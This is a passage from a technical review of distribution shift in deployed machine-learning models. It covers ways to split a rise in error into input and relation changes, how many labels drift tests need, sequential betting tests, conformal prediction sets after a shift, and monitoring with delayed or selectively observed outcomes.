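The evidence for that is thin, because the two groups contain different tasks. Both models were more accurate in the covariate group, but those tasks seem to have been easier to begin with. On the six census tasks before any shift, XGBoost averaged 84.7 percent in the covariate group and 80.7 percent in the concept group, and TabPFN v2 averaged 85.0 and 81.1 percent. Settings within the same group also differ. In Liu and colleagues' results, the change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for much more of the loss in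 Puerto Rico than in Louisiana, yet both are in the concept group.

### Is the order arbitrary?

Many analyses report two parts instead of three, so one of them has to include the interaction. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) changes the inputs first and then the relation, so the relation part, Σ q(x) · (e′(x) − e(x)), includes the interaction.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, include it in the input part. They study panels of consumers simulated by a language model, which companies survey in place of real customers. Such a panel can contain the wrong mix of people, or its members can answer differently from real people of the same kind. Tigre and Souto cite an earlier comparison of political surveys in which 48 percent of regression coefficients differed significantly between simulated and real respondents,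 and 32 percent of those had the opposite sign.

The table shows how each approach divides the 45 points in the example with two regions.

| Approach | Inputs | Relation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three terms | 0 | 0.9 | 44.1 |
| Inputs first (Singh and colleagues) | 0 | 45 | |
| Relation first (Tigre and Souto) | 44.1 | 0.9 | |
| Average of the two orders | 22.05 | 22.95 | |
| Shared distribution (Cai and colleagues) | 42.4 | 2.6 | |

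The arithmetic in all five rows is correct. Undoing the reversal would lower the error by 45 points, and undoing the move would lower it by 44.1. These add up to almost twice the total rise because nearly all of the rise requires both changes, so there is no natural way to divide it between them.

The choice matters when someone uses the shares to pick a remedy. Suppose 1 percent of a simulated panel but half of a company's real customers are over 60. In the panel, 5 percent of every age group would buy a product. In reality, 95 percent of those over 60 would buy it, and 5 percent of everyone else. The panel's overall figure is therefore 5 percent, while the true figure is 50 percent. Tigre and Souto's formula counts 44.1 of the missing 45 points as covariate shift, which they describe as potentially fixable by reweighting. But reweighting the simulated answers still gives 5 percent. Their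 text correctly warns that reweighting can't repair wrong answers, so the problem is that their formula counts the interaction as covariate shift.

Changing the inputs first makes sense when the question is what we can learn from old labels, because reweighting can then estimate the input term, and everything else requires new labels. When the question is what happened in each month, following the order of events may be more natural. If region B reversed in March and the inputs moved in May, the error rose by 0.9 points in March and by 44.1 in May.

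Economists have long known about this choice from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap between two groups, such as a wage gap, in the same way. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that the choice can reverse a conclusion. Among intensive care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in measurements such as temperature and blood pressure on admission accounted for +2.1 points of the gap with women as the reference group, but −0.7 points with men as the reference group. In the three-term formula, starting from women, the input term is +2.1, the relation term is +4.2 and the interaction is −2.8.

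The −0.7 was not significantly different from zero, and neither was the gap itself, so this case alone is weak evidence. Quintero and colleagues picked it for a closer look from the 139 patient subsets they analysed. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets, but only 2 of these reversals were significant at the 5 percent level. With TabPFN there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant, so more flexible models don't solve the problem. Quintero and colleagues also prove that it can occur with unlimited data.

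Methods based on Shapley values average the two orders, which can hide the disagreement between them. In the heart-rate example, the average for the measurements on admission would be +0.7 points, which doesn't show that the two figures have opposite signs. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists further options, including weights based on the size of each group and a regression on the pooled data, but the analyst still has to choose among them. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both directions. For a change in a model's error, reporting the interaction separately gives the same information.

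The problem disappears if one measures the difference between the datasets instead of the change in error. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* uses an exact identity. If Z records which dataset an example came from, then

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

where I is mutual information, here the amount that the data reveal about Z. But this answers a different question. In the example with regions A and B, with two possible labels and equally large datasets, the inputs contribute 0.28 bits and the relation only 0.02. The relation looks unimportant because few of the old examples come from B, although the rise in error depends on it entirely.

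### Finer decompositions

Measuring error by subgroup can reveal a changed relation between inputs and labels before the input distribution shifts. When only the relation in subgroup B has reversed, the average error is 5.9 percent, which is easy to dismiss, but the error within B has risen by 90 percentage points. The cause is also clear, because nothing else about B has changed.

Singh and colleagues' method searches for such subgroups by testing whether any group above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy because of a change in the inputs or in the relation. The test requires enough labels from the group. If the analyst sets the minimum size at 5 percent of the data, the method misses region B until the inputs shift.

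After finding a problem, the method tests which variables could explain it and keeps those it can't rule out. With little data, most variables would remain for lack of evidence against them, so Singh and colleagues leave the final judgment to a human expert.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, assign each variable a score instead. In their example, a model trained on all patients to predict hospital readmission is then used for patients with heart failure. Their method first separates the loss into parts due to background variables such as age, to diagnoses given those variables, and to the outcome given both. It then calculates how much of the variation in the loss between groups of patients each variable explains.

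Attributing the performance loss to individual variables can point to a specific repair. If one diagnosis code explains most of the loss from the change in inputs, the hospital can check whether doctors now record that diagnosis differently. If they do, changing how they record it may work better than retraining the model. A variable that explains much of the loss from a changed relationship between inputs and outcome could instead indicate a new definition of the outcome, measurement error or a missing variable.

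The extra detail requires Feng and colleagues to assume what it means for the relation to change "with respect to" one variable, and which diagnoses come before others, though they don't need a full causal diagram. They also change the inputs before the relation, so the outcome part includes any interaction between the two. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that several popular methods for splitting the effects by variable can introduce errors of their own.

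## Detecting the change with observed outcomes

If moderators label a random sample of posts after exempting most sarcasm, they will find that the old model is wrong on about 36 in 100 posts instead of 16. About 25 labels would usually be enough to notice the increase.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, describes labelling for monitoring as slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. Much of the work is also wasted, because teams discard the labels when they find that the model is working well. Whether checking is practical therefore depends on how many labels it requires.

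### How many labels a basic test needs

Suppose a model was wrong 5 percent of the time at launch, and a team wants to know whether that has risen to 10 percent. The team picks n recent predictions at random, obtains their true labels and raises an alarm if it finds too many errors. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the rise. The standard approximation is

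n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ is the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 percent targets. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives about 150 labels.

Errors come in whole numbers, so the real test can't hit both targets exactly. With 150 labels and an alarm at 13 errors, the false alarm rate is 3.8 percent and the chance of catching the rise is 75 percent. Lowering the alarm to 12 errors raises these to 7.4 percent and 83 percent.

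| Change in the error rate | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 16% to 36% (sarcasm exempted) | 25 |
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 5% to 7% | 820 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,100 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 12,100 |

When the rise in the error rate is small, detecting one half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. The table assumes that the team knows the old error rate precisely. If the team has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size as the new one, detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent takes about 340 labels from each period.

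Detecting a change confined to rare inputs takes many labels if the inputs are sampled at random. In the earlier example with two regions, every correct answer reversed in region B, which made up 1 percent of the inputs, and the average error rose only from 5 to 5.9 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 3,800 random labels. But a single label from region B would be enough, because an alarm that goes off if the model got that case wrong has a false alarm rate of 5 percent and detects the reversal 95 percent of the time.

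If the team suspects that outcomes have reversed in one of 100 equally common regions of the inputs, it can label three cases from each region and raise an alarm if the model got all three wrong in any region. This test takes 300 labels, gives a false alarm about 1 percent of the time and catches the reversal 86 percent of the time. It works only if the region that changed matches one the team defined in advance.

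### Betting against unchanged data

A deployed model needs repeated testing, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team runs a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate every month on fresh labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent.

Testing after every new example causes a different problem. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that successive tests on a sliding window use almost the same data, so if one test detects no change, the next probably won't either. In their experiments, the false alarm rate at each step was orders of magnitude below the nominal rate. The detector is therefore much less sensitive than its users intended, and they don't know by how much.

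Sequential tests avoid both problems by treating the evidence as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 and bets, label by label, that the error rate has risen from 5 to 10 percent. An error multiplies the capital by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the error rate is still 5 percent, the average multiplier is

0.05 · 2 + 0.95 · 0.947 = 1

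so the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. By a standard result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital in a fair game ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every label, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at 20 with a total false alarm risk of 5 percent. If the error rate is 10 percent from the start, the alarm takes about 160 labels on average.

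This test detects a change more slowly after a long period without one. While the error rate stays at 5 percent, the capital tends to shrink, and after 1,000 labels it is typically below a ten-millionth. If the error rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 970 more labels to recover the losses and reach 20.

One remedy is to divide the starting capital into 1,000 equal parts and begin betting with one more part after each label. The part that starts when the error rate doubles has no losses to recover, but it must grow 20,000-fold, which takes about 490 labels on average. The 5 percent limit still holds because the whole game is still fair.

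### Vovk's two kinds of evidence

The bet on the error rate requires a model and a known starting rate. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, bets against a broader hypothesis, exchangeability, which means that the examples could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Independent examples from an unchanging distribution satisfy it. For each new labelled example, the method takes three steps:

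1. Give every example so far a score for how well it fits its label. For handwritten digits, one such score is the distance to the nearest image of a different digit, divided by the distance to the nearest image of the same digit.
2. Find the rank of the newest score among all the scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and break ties at random. If the examples are exchangeable, every value of this fraction is equally likely.
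3. Bet that the fractions will favour some values over others.

Vovk then splits the evidence between two gamblers. The first sees how the newest example ranks only among examples with the same label, so this gambler can't profit from changes in class frequencies. The second sees ranks based on scores that depend only on the label, and bets on changes in the sequence of labels. Vovk proves that multiplying their capitals also gives a fair bet against exchangeability. If one gambler has turned 1 into 1,000 and the other has turned 1 into 50, the combined evidence is 50,000.

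Vovk calls these parts evidence of concept shift and of label shift, but "concept shift" here means a change in p(x|y), not in p(y|x). When flu became rare at the clinic, only p(y) changed, so the concept-shift gambler would have won nothing, although the chance of flu given a cough fell from 82 to 33 percent. When the cough specialist opened next door, the chance of flu given a cough stayed the same, but the share of flu patients with a cough fell from 90 to 73 percent, so the same gambler could have made a profit.

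Vovk tested the method on the USPS dataset of 9,298 handwritten digit images, with the original training set followed by the test set. In an earlier test that didn't separate evidence of concept shift from evidence of label shift, the value had grown from 1 to more than 10¹⁸. With the distance ratio as the score, the concept-shift part reached about 10¹⁰ and the label-shift part exceeded 10¹⁸, which suggested that label shift alone could explain the earlier result. With a score based only on the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, the concept-shift part was much larger and the label-shift part was smaller.

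The images are clearly not exchangeable, but the size of each part depends on the chosen score as well as the data, so it doesn't measure how large each shift is. The totals are also somewhat inflated, because Vovk chose two settings of the betting strategy partly for their performance on this dataset.

### Prediction sets after a shift

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples that the model didn't see in training to build prediction sets that contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90 percent. Each example gets a score that is high when its true label fits the model's prediction poorly. With 99 examples, the threshold for a 90 percent rate is the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher. If the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so the set contains the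 true label at least 90 percent of the time.

A change in p(y|x) breaks that exchangeability. In the earlier example, 95 percent of the posts that look identical to the model broke the old rules, and 5 percent break the new ones. A 90 percent prediction set calibrated on the old labels could contain only "violation" for these posts. Its coverage on them would then fall from 95 percent to 5 percent when the rules change.

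*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* reports results for a model that recognises human actions, with prediction sets calibrated for 90 percent coverage on one dataset. On recordings from another dataset with different sensors, the sets contained the true action only 50 percent of the time, and almost never for the worst of the five actions. Setting a separate threshold for each action on the old data didn't help. The inputs had changed too, so this was not a pure concept shift.

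Calibrating the old model's prediction sets on new labelled examples restores the 90 percent guarantee, but only on average. If the model is reliable on 90 percent of posts and useless on the rest, the sets can meet the target while missing the true label of every post in the second group.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use the new labels to find out where the old model fails. They split the new examples into two parts. On the first, they train an audit model to predict whether the old model's answer is correct. On the second, they calibrate the sets in one of two ways:

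- They replace the old model's probabilities with ones based on the audit. If the old model predicts "violation" and the audit model gives that answer a 30 percent chance of being right, the new probabilities are 30 percent for "violation" and 70 percent for "permitted". The sets have the 90 percent guarantee on average, even if the audit model is poor.
- They keep the old model's scores but group inputs by the audit model's confidence. The guarantee then holds within each group.

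Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data and on two image datasets. In most tests, 10 percent of the examples in the target population had shifted. They used between 200 and 5,000 new labels for the artificial data and up to 2,000 for the images. Every method reached 90 percent coverage on average, but the usual sets based on the old model missed the true label too often on inputs where that model was unreliable. The audited sets did much better on those inputs without becoming large elsewhere. Retraining the old model on the same few labels produced sets that were too large on both easy and hard inputs.

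The audit can only learn about failures that appear in its share of the labels. If half of 200 new labels go to the audit model, it gets about one example from region B. The coverage guarantee applies to the groups formed using the audit model's confidence, which may differ from the truly reliable and unreliable groups. Zhou and colleagues give a bound for the difference. If the audit puts 2 percent of all inputs on the wrong side of a confidence threshold and the truly unreliable group contains 20 percent of inputs, the guaranteed coverage in that group falls from 90 to 79 percent. If the rules change again after calibration, the new labels are also out of date.

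### Labels for every class

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* studies the stronger guarantee that the sets reach 90 percent coverage in every class at once. Each class then needs its own threshold, which must be computed from new labels of that class.

With m labelled examples of a class, the highest finite threshold the procedure can set is the largest of their m scores. That threshold is still too low if all m scores fall in the lowest 90 percent of the distribution, which has probability 0.9ᵐ. To be 95 percent confident about all K classes at once, the procedure allows each class a risk of 0.05/(2K). A finite threshold therefore requires enough labels that 0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05/(2K). With fewer, the procedure has to include the class in every prediction set, which is safe but uninformative.

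| Classes | Labels per class | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 84 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |

These numbers are only the minimum needed for finite thresholds. At 79 labels per class, the sets in the 60-class experiment were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration on the new labels, which doesn't guarantee coverage for every class with high confidence. At 149 labels per class, they were still 2.25 times as large.

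For thresholds within a tolerance ε of the best possible ones, the paper proves that the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

K · log K / ε²

The ε² arises for the same reason as in the basic test, and it means that halving the tolerance quadruples the number of labels needed. The factor K appears because each class needs its own sample, and the log K appears because all K thresholds must be right at the same time.

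The proof pairs up the classes to show that no method can do much better in the worst case. Each pair has two possible score distributions, and either class can have either one, with the other class getting the remaining one. Any method that finds accurate thresholds must also identify the correct assignment for every pair. With n labels for a pair, the chance of choosing the wrong assignment shrinks no faster than e^(−Cε²n), where C is a constant. There are about K/2 pairs, so this chance must be roughly 1/K or less, which requires n to be on the order of log K / ε².

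The result assumes the team fixes the number of labels for each class in advance and enough scores fall near each threshold. A team that can't choose the class of the next labelled example needs more labels, because it has to wait for rare classes to appear. If a class makes up 0.1 percent of posts, collecting 74 examples takes about 74,000 random labels. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59 percent of the thresholds were still infinite after 31,395 random labels.

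Using too few new labels can also be worse than using none. In the 60-class experiment, ordinary recalibration with 19 new labels per class gave lower coverage in the weakest tenth of the classes than keeping the thresholds from the old data. Recalibration matched the old thresholds at about 42 labels per class.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Many outcomes arrive too late to give a quick warning, but part of an outcome may be visible earlier. A full check of one day's ranking by Sanderink's stock model takes 20 trading days. The partial-horizon monitor makes a first check after five days by calculating the rank correlation between the model's scores and the returns so far. It smooths these correlations and adds up any shortfall:

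C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + μ₀ − x(t) − κ)

Here x(t) is the latest value, μ₀ is its normal level, and κ is a small allowance for noise. An alarm goes off when C(t) passes a limit that Sanderink set on the development data to give a false alarm rate of about 10 percent.

| | Returns after 5 days | Full returns after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, main data | 0.796 | 0.714 |
| AUROC, final 14 months | 0.775 | 0.685 |
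| False alarm rate | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Failures without earlier input drift that each caught, out of 21 | 10 | 5 |

When both monitors detected a failure, the partial one typically did so 25 trading days earlier. Its earlier returns can account for only 15 of those days. The rest probably comes from its faster smoothing, since the other monitor gave more weight to old results.

For the 21 failures not preceded by visible drift in the inputs, the partial monitor had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.393 for a monitor of that drift. Sanderink acknowledges that the comparison is partly circular, because the same drift measure was used to select these failures. The evidence is also limited to historical data on at most 100 stocks, and the partial monitor missed more than half of the 21 failures. It relies on the first five days being informative about all 20. Similarly, a lender who watches for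 missed first payments assumes that they are informative about later defaults.

Without partial outcomes, a team can estimate the missing labels. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) count each unlabelled case using the model's own probabilities, adjusted to match the labels that have already arrived. A post with a 75 percent chance of breaking the rules counts as three quarters of a violation until its true label arrives and replaces the estimate.

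Prati and de Faria show that the bias of the result depends on how wrong those probabilities are, and a concept shift makes them wrong. If labels take 30 days to arrive, every estimate for a sarcastic post in the first 30 days after the exemption still comes from the old rules, so the estimated error rate doesn't rise. The method is useful for measuring performance under stable conditions, but it can't warn of a change in the labels before the new labels arrive.

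A delay that depends on the outcome causes another bias. Suppose defaults happen within a year, while successful loans take two years to repay. After one year, every known outcome is a default. Prati and de Faria find that their correction is only partial when one class is confirmed sooner than the other.

Delay also makes rare classes harder to track. If a class makes up 1 percent of cases, a monitor covers the latest 200 cases, and labels arrive 50 cases late, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the labelled cases belong to that class. If the team labels only a random tenth of the cases, the chance rises to 86 percent. Without a labelled example, the model's error rate on the class is undefined, and Prati and de Faria warn that software which reports it as 0 or 1 creates sudden jumps in the results.

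### When the next observation is the outcome

When a model predicts the next reading of a sensor or counter, the true answer arrives without labelling. A monitor only has to store the prediction and compare it with that reading. A forecast of hourly bike rentals can be checked an hour later. A robot's world model can be checked at the next camera frame, so the observed error in the robot study responded to the slippery floor even though the predictors' disagreement didn't.

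Such a comparison can detect a large change quickly. Suppose the forecast of bike rentals is typically off by 100 bikes, and after a change it is typically off by 150. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, a test with the usual 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent chance of detecting the change needs 18 hourly observations, which is less than a day of data. Real hourly errors tend to be correlated, so detection would take somewhat longer.

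Monitoring prediction errors detects a change only after the first bad predictions, so it can't replace caution where a single mistake is dangerous. The robot also observes only the results of actions it takes, so if friction changes only in a part of the room it avoids, its observed errors stay small.

### Outcomes only for approved cases

Banks face the same problem when they observe repayment only for the loans they approve. Suppose a model rejects 20 of every 100 applicants, and 40 percent of those rejected would have repaid. If that share rises to 60 percent, the model wrongly rejects 12 of every 100 applicants instead of 8, but the results for approved loans stay the same, so more data on those loans wouldn't reveal the change.

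Prati and de Faria describe random audits as a remedy. If the bank approves a random 5 percent of the applicants whom the model would reject, the outcomes of those loans represent all rejected applicants. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent takes about 37 such loans. At one audited loan per 100 applications, the bank has to process about 3,700 applications. It also has to accept the losses on audited loans that default. Audits carry less risk in content moderation, where a second person can check a removed post without putting it back online.

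Without audits, the bank could estimate the missing outcomes from the model's probabilities, but it could not check those probabilities for rejected applicants.

### When error and drift come apart

A rise in the error rate doesn't show which shift caused it. Separating the causes takes the kind of decomposition described earlier. Some variation in the error rate is also normal. Cobb and Van Looveren mention a model that classifies photos of animals. It may always do worse at night, so an alarm based on its errors could go off every night.

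Changes in class frequencies cause similar alarms. When flu became rare at the clinic, the model's error rate rose from 15 to 19 percent, although it still detected 90 percent of flu cases and correctly cleared 80 percent of other patients. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor those two rates instead of the overall error. In their experiments, a detector that monitored such rates raised no extra false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors based on the error rate. But the two rates can change under covariate shift, as they would when the cough specialist opens next door.

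The error rate can also stay the same while the relation changes. Suppose new rules lower the share of violations from 75 to 65 percent of sarcastic posts and from 10 to 3.3 percent of plain ones. In every 100 posts, the old model now makes 14 errors on sarcastic posts instead of 10, and 2 on plain posts instead of 6, so the total is still 16. A team that counted errors separately for each kind of post could detect the rise among sarcastic posts with about 125 labels from that group.

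Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues prove in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) that a change in p(y|x) can leave the error rate unchanged for any sufficiently limited type of model, even with perfect retraining. For example, 17 points in a plane can be given binary labels in 2¹⁷ = 131,072 ways, but if the classifiers divide the points with a straight line, there are at most about 66,000 combinations of a classifier and its number of errors. At least two labellings must therefore share the same best classifier and number of errors. If the true labels switch from one of these labellings to the other, p(y|x) changes but the best classifier and its error rate stay the same.

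A model's error can change even when p(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, stays the same. If the inputs move, a limited model may be able to fit the old inputs and the new ones separately but not both together, so its error changes.

Hinder and colleagues tested common loss-based detectors on streams in which they controlled every change. Most had a low F1 score for finding the one change that affected p(y|x), mainly because of false alarms. On electricity price data, one detector raised an average of 5.4 alarms in the seven stretches where nothing had changed. A model that restarts after each false alarm has less data to learn from, and accuracy fell as restarts became more frequent.

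ShapeDD, a detector that doesn't use the model's loss, did better than many of the others. But in this test, p(y|x) changed only when the inputs changed too, so the result doesn't show that ShapeDD can detect a change in p(y|x) itself.

Labels make it possible in general to detect a change in the joint distribution of inputs and targets. Hinder and colleagues recommend doing this first, then testing separately whether p(y|x) changed. The second test is harder because it has to compare targets for the same inputs at different times. They cite a proof that no single test can do this reliably for every possible distribution. When the inputs are just two kinds of post, sarcastic and plain, the comparison is easy because both kinds keep arriving. When the inputs are images and every image is new, someone has to decide which ones are similar enough to compare.
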